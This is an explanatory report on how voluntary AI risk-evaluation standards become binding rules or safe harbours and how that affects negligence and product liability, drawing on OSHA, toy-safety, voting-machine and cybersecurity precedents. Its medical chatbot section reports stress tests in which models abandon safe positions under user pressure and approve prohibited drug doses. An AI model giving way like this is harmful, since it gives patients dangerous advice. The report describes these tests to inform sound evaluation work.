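# How legislatures shape standards for evaluating AI risk, and how voluntary standards become rules and affect liability

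## What standards are, who writes them, and what legal force they can have

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly require companies to evaluate AI risk, which means testing and assessing an AI system to find out what harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. Legislatures rarely write the tests. In the United States, Congress usually tells a technical agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to write guidance, while the European Union orders standards from private bodies. A state law, a regulator or a court may later give one of those documents legal force that its writers could not give it. The outcome of a lawsuit may then depend on whether a company followed a document that was originally optional.

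### Standards and their authors

A standard is a written, agreed way of doing, measuring or managing something. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) gives the example of the PDF file format, which Adobe released in 1993 and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made an open standard in 2008. Nobody has to use it. The US government's definition of standards, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119, Revised* (2016), is broad. It includes definitions of terms, test methods, management practices and labelling rules, but excludes codes of ethics.

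A voluntary consensus standard is developed through an open process, usually by a private body, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract says so. Under the circular, any interested party must be able to take part, and no single interest may dominate. The body must also publish its procedures, give people time to object, and provide a way to appeal. Consensus means "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

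ISO writes international standards for many industries. For computing, it works jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so the names of those standards begin "ISO/IEC". The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that publishes its own standards. In Europe the main bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. They write some standards, called harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law.

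Unlike the private standards bodies, NIST is a government agency. It is part of the US Commerce Department and does not regulate companies. Its guidance is a government document even when it invites public comments on a draft. Congress sets part of its agenda. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the 2020 act in which Congress ordered the risk framework that became the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST also helps draft private standards. In its "zero drafts" pilot project, it prepares a text as fully as it can and submits it to a private-sector committee as a proposed consensus standard. AI testing is one of the two topics it chose for the pilot.

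### Measuring, managing and passing

People use the phrase "AI standard" for documents that do quite different jobs. A measurement method describes how to run a test so that others can repeat it and trust the result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, belongs here. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that evaluates advanced AI models, and it covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the scores. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a four-stage method with which an organisation can design a test of its own. The office's newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with "uplift", roughly how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. ("SI" stands for "super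 intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

A management-system standard describes how an organisation should manage risk, including who is responsible, what they must write down and when they must review it. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO describes as the first international standard of its type. India has republished the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Under the standard, a company must assess the likelihood and consequences of each risk, choose measures against it, and have designated managers approve whatever risk remains. The company must also set its own criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", so two companies can both conform even if one accepts a risk that the other would reject.

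A performance threshold states what result is good enough. For example, the label of one common paracetamol product sets a maximum of 1,000 mg at a time and 3,000 mg in a day. Thresholds are the hard part of a standard, because whoever sets one decides how much harm to accept. People who write measurement methods often avoid that decision. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, puts the interpretation of results outside the scope of its guidance on evaluations. The White House circular makes a related distinction, advising agencies that mainly empirical test methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors.

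### Two ways to test a medical chatbot

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built one called DoseBench from 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two people applied the dosing rules on the drug labels to classify each question as yes, no or ambiguous, and they agreed on 222 questions. Eight language models then answered every question five times, and each model's most common answer counted.

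The models got between 44.8% and 62.2% right, while answering "no" to everything would have scored 49.6%. But accuracy was a poor guide to danger. Two models scored almost the same, 53.0% and 54.3%, yet one wrongly approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and the other 48.2%. An accuracy threshold would treat these two models as equals even though a threshold for false approvals would separate them, so much depends on which measure a standard tells testers to use. Five of the eight models were fairly small, older open models, so these rates are weak evidence about the best chatbots of late 2026.

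An adversarial test is designed to find failures rather than to sample ordinary questions. Engineers often call this red-teaming, which NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *MedPRESS* (2026), a simulated patient pushes a chatbot towards an unsafe answer by telling it that other people do the same, then citing outside evidence, and finally challenging it directly. Many models started with the safe position but later abandoned it. By the last turn, 75.7% of replies agreed with something unsafe.

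Chatbots may give unsafe replies even without an attack. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) fixed their follow-up questions in advance instead of adapting them to the chatbot's replies. Their imaginary user announces a plan to self-treat a serious condition, asks for medication advice, and then asks twice more in different words. Across eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first request to 63.0% on the second. A developer who tested only the first reply would have greatly underestimated how often the models gave unsafe advice, and a standard that recommended only that test would have encouraged the mistake.

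### Negligence, product liability and penalties

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The injured person (the claimant) must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level of caution the law requires), and thereby caused a real injury. Proving something in a civil case generally means showing that it is more likely than not. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position, regardless of what the defendant sincerely believed. In an English case from 1837, neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his haystack might catch fire. He disagreed, but the haystack did catch fire and burned their buildings, and the court held him liable.

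Product liability focuses more on the product than on the seller's conduct. The claimant argues that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and in many US states can bring some of these claims without proving carelessness. A standard can serve as evidence that a safer design was feasible. Some courts are wary of it because evidence of how careful the industry is can draw the jury's attention back to the maker's conduct. For chatbots, there is first a dispute over whether this kind of software is a "product" at all.

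The state imposes regulatory penalties when an agency or attorney general shows that a company broke a rule. The company then pays a fine or must change what it does. Often the state does not have to prove that anyone was hurt, and the money does not normally go to a victim. A legislature can therefore protect companies from penalties without limiting private lawsuits, or the reverse, depending on how it words the protection.

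### One injury, seven legal effects

DoseBench includes a real question about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. One model approved this dosing because it checked the 4,000 mg daily total but not the limit on a single dose. Suppose a man follows that answer from a chatbot for two weeks, damages his liver and sues the developer for negligence. Suppose also that a published standard recommends a dosing test before release, and that the developer either ran this test or skipped it.

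If the standard is *guidance only*, no law mentions it and no agency can fine a developer for ignoring it. The test does not affect the man's case either way. He wins if he can prove his case from other facts, such as earlier complaints that the company dismissed.

Guidance often reaches court anyway, because either side can offer it as evidence of what a careful developer does. The man still has the burden of proof. If the developer skipped the test, the man's expert will call that careless, but he must also persuade the jury that the test would have exposed the fault and that fixing it would have prevented his injury. A developer that ran the test has some proof of care. But if the results showed the model approving half of all prohibited doses, the man can use them to prove that the company knew about the fault. In their survey of reported technology cases, Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance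 is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself.

A legislature can also impose a *duty to disclose* whether a developer uses the standard. The developer may lawfully answer that it does not. To impose a penalty, a regulator must prove that the statement is missing or false, so a developer that skipped the test and admitted it owes no penalty. The man's burden does not change, but he now has a public admission to show the jury. If the developer claimed to have run a test it never ran, the regulator wins its case, and the man may have a second claim, for deception, if he relied on the statement.

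Companies usually want more than this, which they tend to call a "safe harbour", a general name for legal protection given to those who follow a stated practice or standard. The term can mean three things, and the man's chances vary a good deal depending on which one applies.

The mildest is a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion that the court must start from but that the other side can overturn with evidence. Suppose a statute presumes that a developer who ran the test took reasonable care, and the developer produces records to prove it ran the test. The injured user can then win only by showing that the developer was careless anyway, perhaps because it tested an older version of the model or saw bad results and did nothing. A developer who skipped the test gets no presumption, and the case proceeds as an ordinary negligence suit. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act presumes that systems meeting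 harmonised standards conform to the act's own requirements, not that the developer was careful towards an injured user.

An *affirmative defence* defeats a claim even if the claimant has shown the violation, but the defendant must prove it. Here the man first proves carelessness, causation and injury. The developer then has to prove that it met each condition in the statute, for instance that it ran the test, kept the results and corrected what it found. If it succeeds, the man loses even though he has proved that the company was careless. In practice, this is how the defence differs from a presumption, which his proof of carelessness would have overturned. Gaps in the records now hurt the developer, and a developer that skipped the test has no defence and loses.

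*Full immunity* bars the claim. The developer shows that it qualifies, here by having run the test, and the judge dismisses the suit, possibly before the man has seen any internal documents. He loses however strong his evidence is, unless the statute makes an exception for something like gross negligence. A developer that skipped the test has no immunity and must defend the case. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can also bar his claim if it covers state liability law, and it need not depend on any test.

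The far end is a *binding requirement*. A legislature or regulator can create one through incorporation by reference, naming the standard in a law or regulation without reprinting it. To win a penalty, the regulator then has to prove only that the developer skipped the test, not that anyone fell ill. In the man's own suit, the violation can establish carelessness by itself (called negligence per se) if the rule was meant to protect people like him from this kind of harm. He must still prove that the missing test led to his injury.

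A developer that complies with the requirement owes no penalty, but the man can still sue it. Hurwitz and Lu describe such requirements as a floor, and compliance shields a company from liability only where the law specifically grants that protection. A legal requirement is the most forceful way to impose a standard, but it may protect a compliant company less than an affirmative defence would. What counts as compliance also depends on the kind of standard. If the law requires a developer to run the test but sets no threshold, a company whose model approved 48.2% of the prohibited doses has fully complied.

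## 1970 to 2017: how voluntary standards became binding in US law before AI

Long before anyone wrote a voluntary standard for AI, Congress made voluntary standards binding for workplaces and toys, and it let the states do so for voting machines. The laws differ most in who chose the standard and in what happens when its writers revise it. How each law handles revisions explains why many US limits on workplace chemicals date from 1971, while the binding toy standard has been updated several times since 2009.

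### Workplace safety: adopt everything within two years

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the Labor Department power to inspect workplaces and penalise employers who broke its safety rules. The department set up the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to do this, but the new agency had few rules to enforce. Writing them one at a time would have taken years, so Congress told the department to adopt existing standards. Section 6(a) of the act, reprinted in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, required the Secretary of Labor to turn "any national consensus standard, and any established Federal standard" into a binding rule during the two years after the act took effect. The Secretary could refuse only on finding that a standard would not improve safety or health for particular employees. If two standards conflicted, the more protective one prevailed.

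The definition of a national consensus standard in the U.S. Code (2010) resembles the modern one. It required substantial agreement among the people affected, reached through a process that allowed for diverse views. Established federal standards were safety rules that some part of the government already applied.

Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer them before the rule becomes final. Section 6(a) waived those steps. Employers were also badly placed to object, because Congress had accepted their claim that they already followed the consensus standards. Bill Brogan, who joined OSHA soon after it opened, recalled in EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety* that industry had used this argument to oppose the act.

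OSHA published its first consensus standards on May 29, 1971, about a month after the act took effect in late April. Within a year it had adopted more than 4,000 standards for general industry.

The committees behind these documents had not been drafting law, and they included fussy or outdated recommendations that mattered little when nobody would be fined for ignoring them. One standard from the 1920s called for toilet seats with a split front, and Brogan still remembered the "howls" about it decades later. Another required "retiring rooms" for women, which OSHA dropped in the mid-1970s, according to the Department of Labor's *John Stender Administration, 1973-1975*. Large employers knew the consensus standards well, but they felt differently about them once the government was going to enforce them, according to the department's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*. In 1978 OSHA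 revoked more than 900 provisions as irrelevant to safety.

The wording of voluntary standards also made some of them hard to enforce. Standards bodies use "shall" for what a user must do to conform and "should" for advice. OSHA changed a "should" to a "shall" in a scaffolding standard, and in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977) a federal appeals court refused to enforce the result. The court reasoned that Congress had let OSHA skip public comment in order to adopt existing standards, and OSHA had altered this one. An agency that wants to enforce a document consisting mostly of advice therefore has to rewrite it through the slower procedure, which includes public comment.

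The exposure limits have caused the most lasting problem. A permissible exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that an employer may allow in the air workers breathe. It is a performance threshold, and setting it wrongly can make people ill. OSHA's 1971 limits covered more than 400 substances. Most came from a private association of industrial hygienists' 1968 list, which the Labor Department already applied to federal contractors. In January 1989 OSHA tried to update the limits with a single rule on 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 limits, set limits for 164 substances that had none, left 51 unchanged and raised one (OSHA 1993).

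The shortcut had expired long before then. Under the ordinary procedure in section 6(b), OSHA has to support a rule with substantial evidence, and in July 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that it had not done so for the update. ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a summary of the decision, notes that OSHA had adopted the original limits without a public hearing or comment. To replace them, OSHA had to show for each substance that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that employers could feasibly meet the new limit. The court struck down the whole update, including the limits for the 164 newly regulated substances.

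Although Congress had made the limits very easy to adopt, it left them very hard to replace. Between 1971 and 1989, OSHA issued only 24 standards for individual substances in the ordinary way, so working through 428 was not realistic. OSHA was still reconsidering how it makes such rules in a later notice (OSHA, 2014).

Section 4(b)(4) of the act leaves existing rights and liabilities for workplace injuries unchanged, so an employer who meets every adopted standard gains no immunity from lawsuits.

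### Consumer products: from relying on standards to requiring them

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods. In 1981 Congress restricted its power to write rules, and the wording is still in the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards*. The Commission "shall rely upon voluntary consumer product safety standards" instead of issuing its own whenever compliance with the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely.

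Under this law, an industry can avoid a new mandatory rule by writing an adequate voluntary standard and following it. This may get safer products into shops sooner than a contested rule would, but it also prevents the Commission from imposing a rule merely because it would be better than the standard. There are some safeguards. The standard must already exist in final form, and in 1990 Congress told the Commission to monitor whether companies comply.

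The two conditions exclude some standards. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) lists cases in which the Commission departed from private standards. In 2003 the Commission rejected a standard on lead in candle wicks because the standard was technically unsound and few companies were likely to follow it. Its 2000 bunk-bed rules go further than the private standard to stop children from becoming trapped.

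For a few products, Congress made a named standard mandatory without first asking whether it was adequate. It did this in 1990 for automatic garage door openers, which can trap people under a closing door. From 1991 every new opener had to meet the entrapment requirements of UL 325, a standard from the private testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories. Congress also wanted an additional safety feature, and it gave Underwriters Laboratories until June 1, 1992 to require one. If it did not, the Commission had to start writing the requirement itself and finish by October 31.

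In 2008, after a year of toy recalls over lead paint and loose magnets, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act turned most of ASTM F963, the toy standard of the private body ASTM International, into a federal safety standard. The act adopted the standard "as it exists on August 14, 2008", the day the act became law. That was the 2007 edition, which became binding in February 2009.

Congress also set rules for later editions, which are now in the U.S. Code. When ASTM revises the standard, it must notify the Commission, which then has 90 days to object. The Commission can object only on the ground that the revision "does not improve the safety" of the toys it covers. If the Commission does not object, the new edition becomes binding 180 days after the notice.

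CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) describes how the latest edition went through these steps. ASTM notified the Commission of the revision on October 23, 2023, and the Commission asked for comments and received two. The Consumer Federation of America and Kids in Danger jointly supported the revision, while the testing company SGS suggested that the requirements for materials that swell in water could be stricter. The Commission judged that the revision improved safety, and the new edition took effect on April 20, 2024, 180 days after the notice.

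The Commission has used its power to object at least once. The 2017 edition contained a clause, which ASTM had added without a ballot, that in effect exempted push and pull toys from a sound limit of 85 decibels. The Commission found that the clause made toys less safe and kept it out of the binding version. In the 2023 edition, ASTM replaced the exemption with a limit of 94 decibels for toys that make noise as the child pushes or pulls them. The Commission's staff calculated that the sound reaching the ear would be similar under this higher limit, because the old limit assumed an ear 25 cm from the toy, and a toddler walking behind a push toy has an ear about 63.5 cm from its wheels. The government has to be able to make such calculations within 90 days, because a revision becomes law unless the Commission objects by then.

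The Commission has no ground for blocking a revision that improves on the old edition but still falls short, though it can add requirements of its own. After accepting the 2023 edition, it wrote a separate rule for water beads, toys that swell and can fatally block a child's intestine. NIST's database of standards used in regulations dates that rule to December 12, 2025 (NIST, 2025). Three days later came a rule on neck floats, which was needed because the ASTM standard had no specific performance requirements for them (NIST, 2025).

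Companies that comply with any of these rules can still be sued, so the standards are floors in the sense described earlier. Under section 25 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, compliance does not relieve anyone of liability under state law. Congress added a separate clause with the same effect to the garage-door law.

### Why federal rules name a dated edition

When a federal agency incorporates a standard by reference, it must specify the edition. The Office of the Federal Register approves each incorporation, and its regulations exclude later revisions. The current toy regulation, *Requirements for toy safety* in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore names ASTM F963-23, "approved on August 1, 2023". Lawyers call this a static reference. A dynamic reference would point to the standard "as amended from time to time", and each new edition would bind people as soon as the private body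 published it.

The date is fixed partly to give fair notice. People need to be able to find out what the law required on a particular day, and the public can comment only on a text that already exists.

The other reason is that the US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Courts have let Congress delegate much of that power to agencies, but they are much more suspicious of delegation to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected in particular that some private companies could regulate their competitors. A standards committee may well include companies that will have to obey the standard. An open-ended reference would let the committee relax or tighten federal law at its next meeting, whereas officials who adopt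 a dated edition have read the text and chosen it.

The toy law falls between these positions because new editions of the standard become binding without a new vote in Congress or a full rulemaking, but a public body can stop them. The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) gives this design some support. It upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company prepares the financial projections used to set the charges that carriers pay. The company is subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission, which has final authority over the projections, although they count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. However, the case concerned financial projections, not rules of conduct or technical standards.

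Fixed editions avoid the constitutional problem but go out of date. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, tells them to review each incorporated standard every three to five years. For uncontroversial updates, OMB (2016) suggests a "direct final rule", which takes effect unless someone submits a serious objection. The Commission used one to put the 2023 toy standard into its regulations. But an agency still needs staff for the reviews, and nobody can sue it for not following OMB's advice.

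Congress has combined the two kinds of reference. In a 2013 law on drywall that corroded metal in homes, it ordered the Commission to limit sulphur content within two years unless a particular ASTM subcommittee first produced a limit the Commission found adequate. If it did, the Commission could enforce that limit as federal law, and later revisions would bind manufacturers 180 days after notice unless the Commission found them inadequate. The threat of a government rule gave the subcommittee a reason to act.

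### A general preference for private standards

Unlike the laws on workplaces and consumer products, which each cover one field, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, a 1995 bill that President Clinton signed on March 7, 1996, applies to the whole federal government. Under section 12(d), reproduced in U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, all agencies "shall use technical standards" that voluntary consensus bodies have developed or adopted. An agency may use something else if the private standard is "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but the head of the agency must explain the choice to OMB. According to the Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, the act continued a shift that OMB had begun in the 1980s with Circular A-119.

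The act binds only agencies, and their obligation is weaker than "shall" suggests. OMB's current circular defines "impractical" to include cases where the private standard would be less useful than another. The circular creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. In practice, an agency that prefers its own standard can use it if it writes a letter explaining why.

Under the circular, agencies keep their responsibility for "determining the level of acceptable risk". They may use a private body's test method and set the passing threshold themselves. The circular does not require them to set their own threshold, though, and an agency that adopts a whole standard also adopts any thresholds in it, as OSHA did in 1971.

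The preference has changed what agencies do. NIST reported that they introduced 16 government-unique standards and eliminated 537 in fiscal year 2000. In its report covering 2008, NIST (2021) counted more than 9,000 citations of incorporated standards in federal regulations. For fiscal year 2024, Reczek counted 83 government standards still in use where a private one was available. An abstract on NIST's website, Reczek (2026), gives a total of 87, including six new ones. Both totals are small, but they leave out the Defense Department and NASA, and agencies need not report their own standards if no similar private ones exist.

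These figures show that agencies rely heavily on private standards, which could be because the standards are good or because writing alternatives is expensive. They don't measure safety. One of the exceptions from 2024 shows what an agency has to do to depart from the preference for private standards. Congress had passed Reese's Law, which requires warning labels on packages of button batteries because they can kill children who swallow them. The Commission compared 14 existing standards, including three Australian ones, concluded that none met the law's labelling requirements, and wrote its own.

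### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies pay for much of their work by selling copies. Once an agency incorporates a standard, some of the law is in a copyrighted document that people may have to buy. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency can incorporate a text only if it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected", which does not have to mean free. Anyone can read the toy standard for free at the Commission's office or the National Archives, but this is of limited help to manufacturers located far from either.

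Many people commented on this point when OMB revised the circular. Some wanted every incorporated standard to be free online, while others wanted the law left unchanged because many standards bodies already offered free read-only copies. OMB declined to define "reasonably available", which it considered the job of the Office of the Federal Register. It gave agencies factors to consider, including the cost of a copy and whether the publisher will let people read the standard free during the comment period for the proposed rule. The Office of the Federal Register had decided in 2014 that agencies must summarise an incorporated standard and explain how to obtain it.

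Public.Resource.Org, a small non-profit founded by Carl Malamud, posts free online copies of standards that have become law. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement in 2013. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for Public.Resource.Org in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*. It held that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes is fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence.

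The court weighed the four fair use factors set by Congress. Public.Resource.Org posted the standards to tell people what the law is, a different purpose from the standards bodies' aim of producing good technical practice. The texts were factual and now had legal force, so copyright protected them only weakly. Public.Resource.Org had to copy each one in full because the whole incorporated text was law. The fourth factor, harm to the standards bodies' market, was less clear. They said free copies would ruin their sales, but they had little evidence of this after years of free posting. They had also issued newer editions of every standard still in dispute. Because regulators update their references slowly, an engineer who wanted the current edition would still have to buy it, which helped Public.Resource.Org's case.

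The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, and its reasoning may not protect a company that sells copies. The decision also binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Another appeals court had gone further in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), holding that anyone may copy a model building code once a town enacts it, although it distinguished laws that merely refer to a standard. Standards bodies have asked Congress to protect their copyright as long as they let people read incorporated standards free online. A bill to do so fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House in July 2024. The EU's highest court considered a related dispute the same year.

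If free access reduces sales, as the standards bodies claim, it could eventually leave fewer organisations willing to write standards. The court found little sign of this so far. The same question would arise if a US agency incorporated ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, into its rules, because ISO sells it.

### Voting machines: federal guidelines that states make binding

In the 2000 presidential election, Florida's punch-card ballots left officials arguing over which votes to count. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which created the Election Assistance Commission. Because running elections is largely up to the states, the act gave this federal agency very little power over them. Section 209 bars it from imposing requirements on states, with a narrow exception for voter registration. Its main powers over voting machines are to publish the Voluntary Voting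 System Guidelines and to certify machines that meet them.

A technical committee chaired by NIST's director drafts the guidelines, and NIST's staff provide research. The election agency publishes the draft, takes public comments and holds a hearing, and two advisory boards review it. The guidelines take effect only if at least three of the agency's four commissioners vote for them. NIST also evaluates the private laboratories that want to test machines and recommends which ones the agency should accredit.

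Section 231 lets states choose whether to use these laboratories, but many state legislatures have made testing mandatory in some form. Some require full federal certification, while others require only a test in an accredited laboratory or against the federal guidelines. Texas, for example, does not allow a voting system unless it complies with the standards that the election agency has adopted, so manufacturers who want to sell there must follow guidelines that are voluntary under federal law.

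The Texas law names no edition, which makes it a dynamic reference. The delegation problem is milder here than with a private standard because a public body adopts the guidelines, but Texas has still tied its law to an agency it does not control. The agency adopted its first guidelines in 2005. From late 2010 until January 2015, it had too few commissioners to hold a valid vote, so it could not adopt a revision that was already in draft. The 2005 guidelines stayed current until the revised edition came out in March 2015, and the next full rewrite took until 2021.

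The act also contains a few binding requirements for machines used in federal elections. One of them, in section 301, requires machines to meet the counting error rate in an earlier set of federal standards, as those standards stood on the day the act became law. The standards set a target of no more than one error in 10 million ballot positions, but a machine could pass its test with up to one in 500,000. Congress made this error rate binding on every state but left almost everything else voluntary.

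### The Cybersecurity Framework: voluntary for companies, binding on agencies

After a cybersecurity bill stalled in the Senate in 2012, President Obama issued Executive Order 13636 on February 12, 2013. The order gave NIST one year to lead the development of a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. It called for voluntary consensus standards wherever possible, and NIST held public workshops to find out what companies were already doing.

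NIST published the framework on February 12, 2014. It lists outcomes under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), with references to existing standards that explain how to achieve them. An organisation describes its current practices, sets a target and plans how to reach it. Because each organisation chooses its own target, the framework has no pass mark and is closer to a management-system standard than to a test.

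An executive order cannot by itself create new legal duties for private companies, but this one directed agencies that already regulated critical infrastructure to compare their rules with the framework and propose changes if those rules fell short. Companies that helped NIST write voluntary guidance therefore had reason to worry that it would become regulation.

Congress addressed this worry in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, which became law that December. It gave NIST a permanent duty to support a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" set of standards for cyber risk, but barred it from requiring particular products or technical solutions. When companies share information with NIST for this work, no federal, state, tribal or local agency may use it to regulate anyone, although companies must still submit whatever other laws require.

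This protection covers only the information that companies give NIST. If a bank tells NIST about a weakness in its systems, its regulator cannot use that disclosure against the bank. But the regulator can base a rule on the published framework if it has the legal authority. State legislatures can also refer to the framework, and from 2018 some of them offered legal protection to companies that followed it. Congress kept the framework voluntary in federal law but did not control how others used it. It took a similar approach in 2020, when it ordered the AI RMF.

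Federal agencies were the first to lose the choice of whether to use NIST's cybersecurity framework. In Executive Order 13800, of May 11, 2017, President Trump told the head of each agency to manage cyber risk with the framework "or any successor document", starting immediately. That wording made the reference dynamic, so agencies had to move to version 1.1 in April 2018 without a new order. The order raised no concern about delegating government power to a private body, because NIST is a government agency and the president was instructing the executive branch. The order created no rights for anyone outside the government.

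Each agency also had to report on its risks within 90 days. In May 2018, OMB published its assessment, rating the cybersecurity programmes of 71 out of 96 agencies as "at risk" or "high risk". It was too early to judge whether the framework helped, but the ratings show that being ordered to use a framework is different from meeting a threshold.

Less is known about adoption by the companies for which NIST wrote the framework. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had no method for determining how widely their sectors had adopted it.

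## 1990 to 2021: safe harbours before AI and what they achieved

A legislature that wants people to follow a voluntary standard can offer them legal protection instead of making the standard binding. In 1990 Maine did this for doctors, in 2002 Congress did it for sellers of anti-terrorism technology, and in 2018 Ohio did it for companies that hold personal data. People call all of these laws safe harbours, although the protection ranges from a possible reduction in a fine to an almost complete bar on lawsuits. Researchers have studied the medical versions in some detail and the others hardly at all.

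### Arguments for and against protection

Supporters mainly argue that safe harbours give companies certainty. "Reasonable care" is vague, and a company may not learn what it had to do until a jury decides, years after the event. If a law names a standard, the company knows in advance. A working group of state attorneys general, CWAG (2021), made this argument for cybersecurity and added that small and medium-sized businesses in particular need consistent guidance. The group acknowledged that its members disagreed, writing that "unanimity on this issue is not possible".

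Protection may also speed up adoption, since voluntary standards can spread slowly. It may also prevent mistaken verdicts, because jurors who know a decision ended badly and hear paid experts disagree about it sometimes blame a careful defendant. Doctors who fear this may practise "defensive medicine", ordering tests mainly to protect themselves in court. Mello and Kachalia (2016), in *Medical Malpractice*, a report for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describe safe harbours as a way to end weak claims early and make defensive medicine less attractive.

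The main objection to safe harbours is that a protected company has no legal reason to do anything the standard leaves out, however cheap and useful it would be. Protection can also continue after the knowledge behind the standard is outdated, just as OSHA's 1971 exposure limits stayed in force. Who writes the standard also matters. Mello and Kachalia warn that medical societies might weaken their guidelines once they know that doctors will use them as a legal defence.

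In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a federal appeals court refused to rely on guidelines that a laboratory cited in its defence. Its reason was that the guidelines' writers had "moved away from disinterested scientific inquiry and into litigation policy" (quoted in Hall, 2025, *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*).

### Two tests and a $200m harm

An example with invented numbers shows when protection discourages further testing. Suppose a company is about to release a medical chatbot that has a 5% chance of causing $200m of injuries. A basic test, which asks single questions about doses, costs $1m and would let the company fix enough faults to cut the chance to 3%. A second test, which asks the chatbot follow-up questions after its first answer, costs another $2m and would cut the chance to 1%.

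Both tests are worth the money. Expected harm (the chance of the harm multiplied by its size) falls from $10m with no tests to $6m with the basic test and $2m with both. Adding the cost of testing gives totals of $10m, $7m and $5m.

*Ordinary negligence law* gives the company a reason to run both tests. A court that knew these figures would call it careless to skip a $2m test that prevents $4m of expected harm. If the company runs only the basic test, it spends $1m and faces a 3% chance of paying $200m, for an expected cost of $7m. If it runs both, it spends $3m and owes nothing even if the harm occurs, because it has taken reasonable care.

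With *full immunity* for running the basic test, the company never pays damages, whether it spends $1m without the follow-up test or $3m with it. It therefore skips the follow-up test, and the public bears $6m of expected harm instead of $2m.

Suppose instead that running the basic test gives the company only a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, which injured users overturn with probability *p*. Running only the basic test now costs the company $1m plus *p* times $6m, while running both tests still costs $3m. Running both is cheaper only if *p* is more than one third. A presumption that claimants almost never overturn therefore works much like immunity.

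These calculations assume that the company knows the probabilities and cares only about its own costs, that there are no legal fees, that everyone who is hurt sues, and that a company that ran both tests never loses. They also assume that claimants must prove the missing test would have prevented their injuries. The follow-up test would prevent two of every three disasters that occur after the basic test alone. That makes prevention more likely than not, so the company pays in full each time. If courts could identify the one disaster in three that the test would not have prevented, and excused the company for it, the threshold would be one half.

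The company must also be able to pay. A start-up with less than about $67m to lose would skip the follow-up test even under ordinary negligence law, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay its victims.

### Mistaken verdicts and missing lawsuits

Now suppose that courts make mistakes, and that a company that ran both tests still loses with probability *r*. Running both tests costs $3m plus *r* times $2m. The company runs the follow-up test only if

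*p* > (1 + *r*) / 3

If careful companies lose 20% of the time, the threshold rises from 33% to 40%. If courts cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, so that *p* equals *r*, the threshold rises to 50%. The formula also covers ordinary negligence law, where *p* is higher because claimants have no presumption to overturn.

Mistakes against careful companies do not necessarily stop them from testing, then, but they can lead to waste. Suppose a third test costs $1m and finds nothing, but persuades every jury to side with the company. A company that has run the two useful tests would buy it if *r* were above 50%. This is equivalent to defensive medicine. A safe harbour that required both useful tests would remove the reason for buying the useless one, and a company that skipped the follow-up test would still be exposed to liability. A problem arises if someone invents the follow-up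 test after the legislature has written the law.

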